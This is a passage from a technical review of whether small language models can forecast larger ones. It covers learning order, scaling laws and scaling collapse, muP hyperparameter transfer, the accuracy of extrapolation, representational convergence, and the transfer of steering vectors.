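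During training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model first got better at predicting this text and then got worse, while the 125-million-parameter model only got better. The small model had apparently stopped at a stage that the larger models reached and then left. This supports the idea of a common path, but it also means that the strong model doesn't keep everything it learns, so the small model has some habits that the large one has already dropped.

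A fully trained small model also differs somewhat from a partly trained large one. Late in training, the smaller Pythia models became worse again at predicting n-gram text, while the larger ones did not. Belrose and colleagues suggest that a large network has room to keep the statistics it learned early alongside what it learns later, while a small one loses some of them.

### The order of abilities in newer models

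Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for a common order of learning among models trained on different data. They tested checkpoints from four model families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks. They counted an ability as having emerged at the first checkpoint with at least 80% accuracy. Copying emerged first, followed by tasks such as capitalising letters, then forming plurals, then translating words, and finally harder reasoning.

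The rank correlation between two models' learning orders averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs. It was lowest, at 0.64, between the largest and smallest models in the study. That pair is the most like a weak model forecasting a strong one, so the average may make learning order look more useful for forecasting than it is.

The result also depends heavily on the definition of emergence. When Liu and colleagues counted an ability as emerging once a model reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and for one pair it was only 0.08. They prefer the fixed threshold because a model whose accuracy peaks at 10% reaches 80% of its best at 8%, when it still cannot do the task. But the fixed threshold puts all the tasks a model never learns in a tie for last place, so part of the correlation may come from models failing at the same hard tasks rather than learning the others in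 the same order.

Some tasks combined two simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". If models must learn the parts before the whole, the combined task should never emerge before either part. It emerged no earlier than either part in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in 3.

### Simple patterns first

One proposed cause of the common order is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complex ones. Belrose and colleagues argue informally for this bias. If a network is smooth enough, its average loss can be written as a sum of terms. The first term depends only on the average input, and later terms depend on how pairs of input values vary together, then triples, and so on. The term for groups of n values is divided by n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so terms for large groups start out very small.

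At the start of training, the simplest statistics account for most of the loss, and training reduces that part first. Belrose and colleagues proved that for text, these statistics are n-gram frequencies, which would explain why language models learn word frequencies before word pairs. However, the argument applies only to the beginning of training and does not predict whether a model will learn translation before arithmetic.

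### Frequent skills first

A second proposed cause is that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it. If we number the skills from the most to the least often used, the model assumes that their frequencies follow a power law:

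frequency of skill k ∝ 1 / k^(1+α)

Each missing skill adds to the loss in proportion to how often the text requires it. A model that has learned the first n skills therefore has an excess loss equal, up to a constant factor, to the sum of the frequencies of all later skills. For large n, that sum is approximately:

excess loss ∝ 1 / n^α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model learns, n, is proportional to the model's size, which gives a scaling law. If data are scarce, n depends instead on how many skills appear often enough in the training text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this argument to repeated text. Further passes over the same text provide no new examples of rare skills, so making a model larger helps less unless it also gets more distinct text.

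Suppose a small model has learned the 100 most common skills and a large one has learned the 1,000 most common. Any skill we find in the small model will also be in the large one, but these shared skills are only a tenth of what the large model can do.

Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 from the losses of six Pythia models. With that value, the small model's 100 skills, which are the most common ones, account for about 76% of the occasions on which the large model uses any of its 1,000. The large model's excess loss is only 17% lower than the small model's. The small model would thus be a good guide to the large one on most ordinary text, but testing it would not reveal the large model's other 900 skills, even if one of them, such as the 500th most common, were a dangerous ability.

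The model also explains why equal loss should mean similar behaviour. The loss determines how many skills a network has, and the fixed order determines which ones, so two networks with equal loss have the same skills. This claim is stronger than the mathematical argument for a shared target in the data, which guarantees agreement only when both networks are nearly perfect.

To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. In each puzzle, the network had to decide whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. Performance on a single puzzle improved suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. Networks with more parameters or more data solved more puzzles, roughly in order of frequency. But the results for networks of different sizes were noisy, possibly because the starting parameters influenced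 which puzzles a network learned. If real models behave this way, two small models with different random seeds would have partly different skills, and each would have some skills that a larger model lacked.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of just one. Either most tokens require several skills, or models do not learn in discrete units. Michaud and colleagues say the assumption of discrete units is probably their riskiest.

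The timing is also in dispute. The quantization model assumes that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), this usually underestimates how fast loss falls over training. The paper proposes a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another, and finds that it seems to fit published scaling laws better. Both models have a fixed order of skills, but they differ in how long a network takes to move through it.

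### Whether "easier first" explains anything

The claim that networks learn easy things first doesn't explain these findings if "easy" just means "learned early", because it is then true by definition. The accessibility score has this problem, since it measures how easy an image is by how early networks learn it. Hacohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why some images are easier. They also found that the same image can be easy in one dataset and hard in another.

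Explaining why networks learn examples in the same order requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on observing how networks learn. Pliushch and colleagues tried several for images, including how varied the pixels were and how many distinct regions an image contained. On Pascal, a collection of everyday scenes, networks learned plainer images first. On a collection of textures, they learned busier images first, and they showed the same tendency more weakly on ImageNet. None of these measures predicts the order in general.

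For text, token frequency is a better predictor of learning order, and anyone can count it before training begins. Chang and colleagues found that models learn frequent tokens earlier and are less likely to forget them. This is only a correlation, and frequent tokens may also be easier to learn for other reasons.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, changed the frequencies directly. They begin with a simple derivation. Each training step follows the average of the adjustments that individual examples call for. If a share p of examples require a missing skill, progress towards that skill is proportional to p. It is also proportional to s, the average push that each of those examples gives in the right direction. If the network has a distance d to go, then:

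time to learn the skill ∝ d / (p × s)

They call p the demand for the skill and d/s its conditional complexity. The complexity is conditional because it depends on what the network already knows. For example, computing the eighth power of a number is much easier for a network that has already learned to square numbers.

In one experiment, networks learned 64 equally complex puzzles and tended to solve the more common ones earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.80. In another, composite puzzles built on the answers to basic ones. When the composite puzzles were 1.1 times as common as the basic ones, networks learned the basic puzzles first. When the same composite puzzles were five times as common as the same basic ones, networks learned most of the composite puzzles first, apparently by finding direct solutions.

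"Frequent first" is a real explanation, because experiments could have contradicted its predictions. The account of complexity is less complete. d and s describe how a network's parameters move during training, so nobody can yet calculate them for a skill such as translation without training a network.

These experiments also imply that a weak model can forecast a strong one's order of learning only if the two train on similar mixtures of data. The mixtures may not need to match closely for basic abilities, though how similar they must be is uncertain. Liu and colleagues compared models including Amber and Crystal, which have 7 billion parameters each. Amber trained mostly on ordinary language and Crystal on a mixture oriented towards code, yet their orders of learning had a rank correlation of 0.87.

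## Small models trace the same training curve as large ones

Models of different sizes might learn the same things in the same order but at different paces. The scaling-limit explanation addresses pace by treating networks of different sizes as approximations of one limiting system, which they approach as size and training grow together. A small training run would then resemble a large one, much as a model ship in a towing tank makes the same pattern of waves as a full-sized ship if engineers scale its speed correctly.

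### The scaling law

The explanation starts from a formula for how loss depends on size and data:

L(t, p) = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

L is the average loss of a model with p parameters after training on t tokens, and L₀ is the floor set by the unpredictability of the text. The term t^(−μ) is the loss due to limited training, and p^(−ν) is the loss due to limited size. The exponents μ and ν (mu and nu) determine how fast each term shrinks. If ν is 0.3, for example, doubling the number of parameters reduces the size term by 19% and leaves the training term unchanged. A suitable choice of units for t and p removes the constants multiplying the two terms. The Chinchilla formula has this form, with μ = 0.28 and ν = 0.34.

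A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more. If the developer always chooses the best split, both terms shrink together as compute C grows, and the formula needs only one variable:

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b), where b = μν / (μ + ν)

The constant a comes from fitting the formula to real runs. If both exponents are 0.3, b is 0.15, and ten times more compute removes 29% of the excess loss.

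OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early and well-known use of this one-variable law. OpenAI fitted the law to smaller models, trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from that run, and later reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

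The idea of a shared limit implies that small and large models follow the same training curve. A forecast of the final loss could succeed even if their curves were quite different.

### Scaling collapse

In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) directly compared the training curves of models of different sizes. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict either the brightness of the next pixel in small greyscale images or the next move in records of chess games. They also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simpler kind of network, to reproduce an artificial mathematical function. Within each group, the models differed in width, the number of units in each layer. The team trained each model for roughly the number of tokens that makes the best use of compute at its size,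 which they estimated from preliminary runs.

The raw loss curves differed in height and length. The team rescaled each one in three steps:

1. Subtract the estimated floor L₀ from the loss, which leaves the excess loss.
2. Divide by the run's own excess loss at the end of training.
3. Measure time as x, the fraction of the run completed.

The last two steps only force the curves to end at the same point, yet the curves for all sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another, a result known as scaling collapse. With a constant learning rate, the curves differed about as much between sizes as between seeds at a single size. When the learning rate fell to zero over the run, the differences between sizes became smaller than those between seeds, in some cases for the whole second half of training. Qiu and colleagues call this "supercollapse".

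Supercollapse partly results from dividing by each run's own final loss. A run whose loss is 1% above average at 80% of training will probably still be about 1% above average at the end, so the division cancels the difference. Only the randomness that enters between those two points remains, and the shrinking learning rate keeps it small. Dividing by the average final loss over many seeds would not produce this cancellation. The loss curves match very closely in shape across model sizes, but this does not mean that a small model can forecast a large model's loss better than a second run of the large model could.

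### Why the curves coincide

The scaling law explains the collapse. Training compute is about 6 × t × p, so with compute fixed, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. That change lowers the size term by ν% of its value and raises the training term by μ% of its value. At the best split the two effects cancel:

μ × t^(−μ) = ν × p^(−ν)

Writing r for ν/μ, this means that the training term at the end of a run is r times the size term, whatever the size of the model:

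t^(−μ) = r × p^(−ν)

When the run is only a fraction x complete, the model has seen x × t tokens, so the training term is larger by a factor of x^(−μ). The excess loss at that point is:

r × x^(−μ) × p^(−ν) + p^(−ν) = p^(−ν) × (r x^(−μ) + 1)

At the end of the run x is 1, and the excess loss is p^(−ν) × (r + 1). Dividing the first by the second cancels p^(−ν), the only part that depends on size:

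rescaled loss = (r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

If μ and ν are both 0.3, then r is 1. Halfway through training, x^(−μ) is 2^0.3, or 1.231, and the rescaled loss is 2.231/2 = 1.116. The excess loss of every model, large or small, is then about 11.6% above its final value. A tenth of the way through, it is about 50% above. If the floor is 1.70, a small model that will finish at a loss of 2.50 is at 2.59 halfway through, and a larger one that will finish at 2.10 is at 2.15.

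The cancellation works only if the training term and the size term keep the same ratio at every size. Training every model for twice its optimal number of tokens would preserve the ratio, but giving large models disproportionately more tokens would not. The estimate of the floor must also be accurate, because any error adds a constant that does not cancel.

The formula applies to a constant learning rate, but developers usually lower the rate during a run. This makes the loss fall faster near the end, so the curves no longer follow the formula. The curves of small and large models still coincide, and Qiu and colleagues offer an explanation. Each batch is a random sample, so the parameter updates are somewhat noisy, and this noise adds to the loss in proportion to the learning rate. In their experiments, the size of the noise relative to the excess loss depended on the fraction of the run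 completed but hardly at all on model size. A different learning-rate schedule therefore changes every curve by the same factor.

This derivation shows that properly scaled runs must share a curve if the scaling law holds, but it does not explain why networks obey the law. One possible reason is that models learn frequent skills first, so a shared order of learning and a shared scaling limit may be parts of the same explanation.

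### How poor scaling breaks the pattern

In the chess experiment, Qiu and colleagues also deliberately used a worse scaling rule, increasing training tokens in proportion to p^1.2 instead of the estimated optimum of p^1.02. A model eight times larger then trained on about 12 times as many tokens instead of about 8. The final losses were only slightly worse than the best possible, but the rescaled curves separated, with larger models making faster relative progress early on and slower progress later.

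The MLP experiment used the same learning rate for every width instead of adjusting it. The training curves separated here too, even among small networks with nearly identical final losses. Models can therefore reach the same loss along different curves, and how similar the curves are across sizes depends on how developers scale the training settings.

The adjustment the team had removed is the maximal update parametrization, or muP. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) explain it in *Tensor Programs V* with a sum of random numbers. If a unit adds up n independent signals with an average of zero, the total is typically about √n in size. Dividing by √n keeps the total stable as n grows, while dividing by n shrinks it toward zero and not dividing lets it grow without limit. The best value of a setting expressed relative to √n therefore approaches a fixed number as n increases, so researchers can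 find it with a moderate n and reuse it for a much larger one.

Training complicates this, because an update changes many weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes add up in proportion to n instead of √n. Under standard settings, the output of a very wide network can become extremely large after a single step. muP scales each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that an update has about the same effect on the layer's output at any width. With Adam, a common optimizer, muP divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by their width.

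Under the standard scheme, the best learning rate for an MLP changed roughly tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under muP, the best learning rate for a width of 128 was also the best for 8,192. Yang and colleagues used this to tune a 40-million-parameter model and copy its settings to one with 6.7 billion parameters, which did better than the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, don't carry over in the same way because they depend on the amount of data as well as on the network.

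### What happens as networks get wider

muP works because networks that use it approach a definite limit as their width goes to infinity. Earlier theories of infinitely wide networks described a limit in which the internal features stay fixed during training, which is unlike what real networks do. In the muP limit, networks still learn features.

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) tested how close real networks come to that limit by training networks of many widths for the same number of steps. On an easy image task, a width of 128 was enough to match the widest networks for a full pass through 5 million images. ImageNet required a width of about 512. A transformer trained on Wikipedia text required about 4,000, which is within the range of real language models.

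On the harder tasks, narrow and wide networks performed alike early in training, but then the narrow ones fell steadily further behind. Part of the gap came from randomness in the starting weights, which matters less in wide networks. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes this part, but the average still did worse than a single wide network. In simpler networks, the team traced the rest of the gap to how the task was spread across the directions in which a network learns. Width barely affected the speed of learning in each direction, but more of the task lay along the slow directions in narrow networks.

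These differences grow during training, while the match in scaling collapse lasts for the whole run, because the two studies compare models differently. Vyas and colleagues held training time fixed and varied the width, so a narrow network gradually reached its limits while a wide one kept improving. Qiu and colleagues trained larger networks for longer and compared models at the same fraction of their runs. A small model therefore closely matches a large one at the same step only early in training, which fits the earlier finding that Pythia models of every size pass through the word-pair stage at similar steps. Later, small and large models match in relative progress rather than in the losses themselves.

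Networks of different sizes match less closely when they train repeatedly on the same data. When Vyas and colleagues trained on the same images many times, even the widest networks still differed in their performance on those images. When some of the labels were wrong, some averages of narrow networks did better on new images than averages of wide ones. Similar reversals occur when language models of different sizes train repeatedly on the same text.

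### Collapse in practical language models

Qiu and colleagues trained networks that were tiny by current standards, none of which learned from ordinary text. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, looked for the same pattern in language models with 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They found it when three things were the same at every size: the shape of the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter, and the optimizer's timescale. The timescale is the fraction of the run over which an update still has much effect on the parameters, and it depends on the learning rate, weight decay and batch size.

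Many well-known families fail these conditions. The training curves of Meta's Llama-2 models do not collapse, because both the tokens per parameter and the timescale varied with size. The Pythia curves should not collapse either, since every size trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which is about 4,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest.

Bergsma and colleagues used the shared curve to find a fault in one of their training runs. The loss of a 1.8-billion-parameter model visibly rose only after 90% of training, but comparing it with the rescaled curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem had started at around 60%. They traced the problem to a numerical error that occurred only with certain batch sizes, in the code that computed the loss. After they fixed the error and restarted from an earlier point, the run followed the smaller model's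 curve closely.

Bergsma and colleagues divided by the final loss without subtracting the floor, which makes their curves look closer together than those of Qiu and colleagues would on the same scale. They report that the curves aligned best this way, but Qiu and colleagues found that subtracting the floor was necessary. The reason for the disagreement is unclear. Among Bergsma and colleagues' models with the most tokens per parameter, the training loss of the larger ones fell below the shared curve late in the run, although their loss on new text stayed where the team expected it.

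### Forecasting a whole training run

If the scaling law predicts where a run will end and the shared curve gives its shape, the two together predict the loss at every moment of a run that has not yet happened:

loss at fraction x ≈ L₀ + (rescaled loss at x) × (predicted final excess loss)

Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, developed this into a forecasting method. They leave out the first part of training, where the curves match poorly, and subtract the number that best aligns the curves. Using models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters, they forecast the entire loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. The average error was 0.16%, and would have been 1.06% with the simpler procedure of Qiu and colleagues.

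Bu and colleagues also applied the method to MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model that uses 80 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Training it took about 130 times as much compute as training the largest of the small models used in the forecast. The predicted curve was off by 0.34% on average, and the final loss by less than 0.3%. However, they made this forecast after Microsoft had published the results, and they used the first 3 of the large run's 95 checkpoints to help fit the curve. This makes it weaker evidence than the Delphi forecast, which the Marin team recorded in advance. According to Microsoft's own scaling law, the model's final loss is about 0.80, of which only 0.11 is excess, so an error of 0.3% in the loss is about 2% of the excess, which is still small for a forecast across such a large gap in compute.

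The total magnitude of a model's parameters also followed a shared curve, though one with a different shape from the loss curve. This suggests that networks of different sizes are also similar internally, at least by this crude measure.

*Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) derives a formula that predicts how a change of schedule will alter the curve. It gives the loss at any step from the learning rates and batch sizes used up to then. The derivation assumes that the loss is convex, or shaped like a single bowl. Neural network losses are not convex, but the formula still fitted their loss curves closely after an initial phase. Models of different sizes also continued to share a curve when trained with a batch size schedule derived from the formula.

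### How accurate extrapolation usually is

Most of these results come from teams that designed their small models to predict larger ones. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) measured how well extrapolation works for models that developers had trained for many other reasons. They collected the losses of 485 models from more than 40 families, fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, and used them to predict the loss of the largest model in each family.

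At best, the scaling laws typically predicted the largest model's loss with an error of about 4%. Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%, so the scaling laws were clearly useful. An error of 4% is also close to the lowest anyone could expect, since repeated runs of the same design can differ by up to 3.5%. But for a model with a loss of 1.91 and a floor of 1.69, a 4% error is about a third of the loss above the floor.

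Choshen and colleagues also tried borrowing the size term of the scaling law from another family, so that a developer would not have to train several sizes. For the OLMo family, this method predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. It failed badly for OPT, where forecasts for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when made from an 8.7-billion-parameter model, and still off by 15% when made from a 30-billion-parameter one. Evidently, even when models within a family share a limit, the scaling law can differ between families.

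They found two ways to improve a forecast without much extra compute. One is to fit the scaling law to losses from checkpoints throughout each run, leaving out roughly the first tenth, instead of only to final losses. The other is to train several small models instead of one larger one, because a single unusual run can spoil the fit.

The gap between 4% error and less than 0.5% is what we would expect if small models follow the same training curve as large ones only under proper scaling. But this is not a clean test, because the studies also differ in their models, how far they extrapolate and how they measure error.

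### Equal loss and equal behaviour

The main objection to this explanation is that a loss curve averages over many predictions, so two models can follow the same rescaled curve while learning different things. In the second half of training, one might improve at chemistry and the other at French, with the same relative effect on the loss. OpenAI noted in the GPT-4 report that performance on an individual programming problem can get worse as models grow, even though the average improves predictably. Test scores are related to loss even less directly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found that multiple-choice results also depend on how much probability a model gives to the wrong answers.

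Halfway through their training runs, a small and a large model on a shared curve have made the same relative progress, but the large one has a lower loss, meaning it predicts text better. To conclude that they behave alike, we need separate evidence about individual predictions, such as the finding that OPT models of different sizes make similar predictions when their losses are equal.

Vyas and colleagues tracked the score that networks gave to the correct answer for a single test image and for a single hidden word in a text. The widest networks gave nearly the same scores throughout training. Across the whole test set, the scores of narrower networks moved steadily closer to the widest network's as width increased. This is some evidence that the networks approach a limiting system, which would fix every prediction and not just the average.

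Networks agreed closely on single examples only when they were already wide for their task, and all of them had trained for the same number of steps. Forecasting usually involves a small model that is far from the limit and a large one trained on much more data. For such a pair, the shared curve is good evidence of the large model's average loss and of whether its training is going well, but weak evidence of which questions it will answer correctly.

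## The view that models come to represent the world alike

Forecasting individual answers would be easier if small and large models processed each input in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, data and training objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces".

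The Platonic view takes its name from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of objects. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same dog. A network that learns from photographs and one that learns from text might therefore come to represent the world in the same way. On this view, models could become alike with no training data in common. Another possible explanation is that the training data decide the outcome, and models become alike because they imitate the same text.

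### How researchers compare two representations

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, which is that layer's representation of the input. The numbers in one network do not correspond in any fixed way to those in another, so researchers compare the relations between inputs, checking whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

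Suppose two networks each represent a word by a single number:

| | dog | wolf | trout | salmon | eagle | hawk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | −11 | −9 | −1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Network B | −1 | 1 | −11 | −9 | 9 | 11 |

For each word, the mutual nearest-neighbour score finds the k closest words in each network and calculates the share that the two sets have in common. It then averages these shares over all the words. With k = 1, the score here is 1, because in both networks "dog" is closest to "wolf", "trout" to "salmon" and "eagle" to "hawk".

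Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of words at once. After subtracting the average vector from every word's vector, it takes the inner product of each pair, which means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If a and b are the inner products for the same pair in networks A and B, then, summing over all pairs (including each word with itself):

CKA = Σ ab / √(Σ a² × Σ b²)

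The score is 1 if the two sets of inner products are proportional. In the example it is only 0.26, because network A places the fish between the other two groups, while network B places the dog and wolf there. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the overall arrangements are only slightly similar.

### Evidence from pictures and captions

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the representations of models that performed well on more image tasks were more alike than those of models that performed poorly.

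They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. Language models that matched the vision models more closely also scored higher on tests of common sense and mathematics.

The highest nearest-neighbour score was only 0.16, meaning the networks shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. In a set of 1,024 pairs, unrelated networks would share about 0.1 neighbours per item, so the similarity is real but small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

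They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every observation preserves all the information about an event. In that world, some training methods make the inner product of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to:

ln [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

This measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, these frequencies are the same for pictures and for text, so the two networks learn the same inner products. Real pictures and sentences do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they found that more detailed captions raised the similarity score. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the computer vision researcher Alexei Efros objects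 that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, unlike most data.

### Three pressures towards a shared representation

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons for convergence. The first is the number of tasks. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer suit a thousand tasks than suit ten, and predicting varied text involves many tasks. The second is capacity. A large network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, while two small ones may miss it in different ways. The third is simplicity. A large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size.

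All three give much more reason to expect strong models to resemble one another than to expect a weak model to resemble a strong one. The same is true of the mathematical argument for a shared target in the data. The capacity argument also suggests that small networks should differ both from large ones and from one another. Shared representations can explain forecasting only if small models already have a rough version of the representations that large ones have.

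### Similarity that arises by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks are unrelated.

One cause is the width of the layers. Suppose two unrelated networks represent n items with d numbers each. Some of their inner products will match by coincidence, which gives CKA a chance value of order d/n. With 100 numbers per item and 1,000 items, this is about 0.1, and it grows as the layers get wider. The chance value for nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width, because that is the probability that a given item is among k picked at random from the other n − 1. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, it is just under 0.01.

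The other cause is depth. Researchers do not know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. That means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks. With more comparisons, the highest score tends to be higher by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation test:

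1. Compute the highest score over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer, and compute the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times, and find the threshold that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Calculate (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or use zero if the score is below the threshold.

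For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. Shuffling removes any real relation between the networks but leaves their width and depth unchanged, so the threshold shows how high a score width and depth alone can produce.

The team applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive mainly to short distances showed no similarity after the correction. More capable models are therefore more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues name this narrower claim after Aristotle, Plato's student, and say it refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

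### Is the agreement only local?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. For each network, the researchers built a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length, and counted the links that two networks' trees shared. This overlap also grew with model size after the permutation test. Across the same 204 pairs, its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968.

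They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the networks. With a lenient rule, 83% of the overlap remained. Stricter rules left 35% and then under 6%. Some of this fall was inevitable, because the strictest rule removed almost two thirds of a link's weight for a 1% mismatch in length. The overlap also grew less with model size as the rules became stricter, which is more informative than the fall itself. Like Gröger and colleagues, they found that the networks agreed much more about which items belong together than about distances.

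In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) question both analyses. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links the vision and language models shared, so the spanning-tree result mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour result.

Shi and colleagues also argue that the overall arrangements may still converge. The permutation test sets its threshold from the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be those with the most real similarity. If those chance scores grow faster than the real ones as models get larger, the corrected score can fall while real similarity rises. In the LLaMA-1 family, which had only three sizes, the correction changed the rank correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In Pythia, it changed only from 0.93 to 0.89. When the team compared fixed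 layers instead of searching for the best pair, CKA kept the direction of its trend after the correction in all four families studied. However, scaling the vectors differently reversed the trend in one family, so the evidence for convergence in the overall arrangement remains unsettled.

Nearest-neighbour scores also depend on the size of the test set. *Back into Plato's Cave*, another critique that Shi and colleagues examine, found that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on larger sets of images. When Shi and colleagues measured the overlap, it fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. An image's ten nearest neighbours are much more alike when drawn from 16,384 images than from 256, so the models must agree on finer distinctions to score well. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about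 twice the chance level to about 14 times.

### Similarity among language models

Forecasting usually involves two language models, which should be easier to match than a language model and a vision model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared 23 language models with 160 million to 32 billion parameters, including Pythia. For each word, Murphy and Brostow found the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, then compared how the models arranged these directions for 1,456 words. They used a version of CKA whose chance value is zero at any width and compared layers at fixed relative depths. These two choices avoid both problems that Gröger and colleagues identified.

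In late layers, the average similarity between models from different families was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when the team shuffled the words. Much of this similarity was already present in the vectors that models use to score output words, which had a similarity of 0.64. Similarity rose by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in size, mostly below 1 billion parameters, and then levelled off. So small models arrange words in a way that is only somewhat less typical than that of large models.

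This result could arise just because the models learned from similar text, so it does not by itself show that they learned about the same world. Murphy and Brostow removed the part of the similarity that simple statistics of word use could explain, and 0.72 remained. They also tested image classifiers that had never trained on text. Directions carried over from language models raised the odds of the intended class about twentyfold, which in log-odds was 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own directions. Image and language models do seem to share some structure, but it accounts for a minority of what steers an image classifier.

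### Moving directions from small models to large ones

Researchers can steer a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its representations while it runs, for example to make it mention elephants or express less doubt. If a vector found in a small model has the same effect in a large one, the two models use some of the same internal structure. Since the models have different widths, researchers usually first fit a linear map from the small model's vectors to the large one's.

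Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. A direction carried over by this rotation changed the probabilities of other words in much the same pattern as the receiving model's own direction did, with a rank correlation of 0.72 in late layers. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.78. The language models in each pair were similar in size, so this experiment does not test transfer from weak to strong models.

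Other researchers have tested transfer between models of different sizes. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) took a steering method learned on GPT-2 Large and applied it to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved directions from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, where most had similar effects. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also steered a 9-billion-parameter model with directions from a smaller one. Translating the individual features that made up a direction worked better than translating the direction as a whole.

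*VERS* (2026) made the largest jump in size, taking a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and applying it to larger Qwen3 models. Applying the direction shortened the models' reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs that expressed doubt at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters. A tool for reading internal states transferred less well. Trained on the small model, it describes a state in words and then reconstructs the state from the description. Its reconstructions captured 63% of the variation in the small model's states, but only 33% to 39% in models with 8 and 30 billion parameters.

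These results offer a way to study a large model with less computation. A safety researcher could find a direction for some trait in a small model and then look for it in the large one. But fitting the map requires the large model's internal states, so the large model must already exist, and this is not a forecast in the sense of the Delphi result. In *VERS*, the strength of the steering also had to suit each model. A small model can also supply directions only for what it has learned.

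### Same answers, different internals

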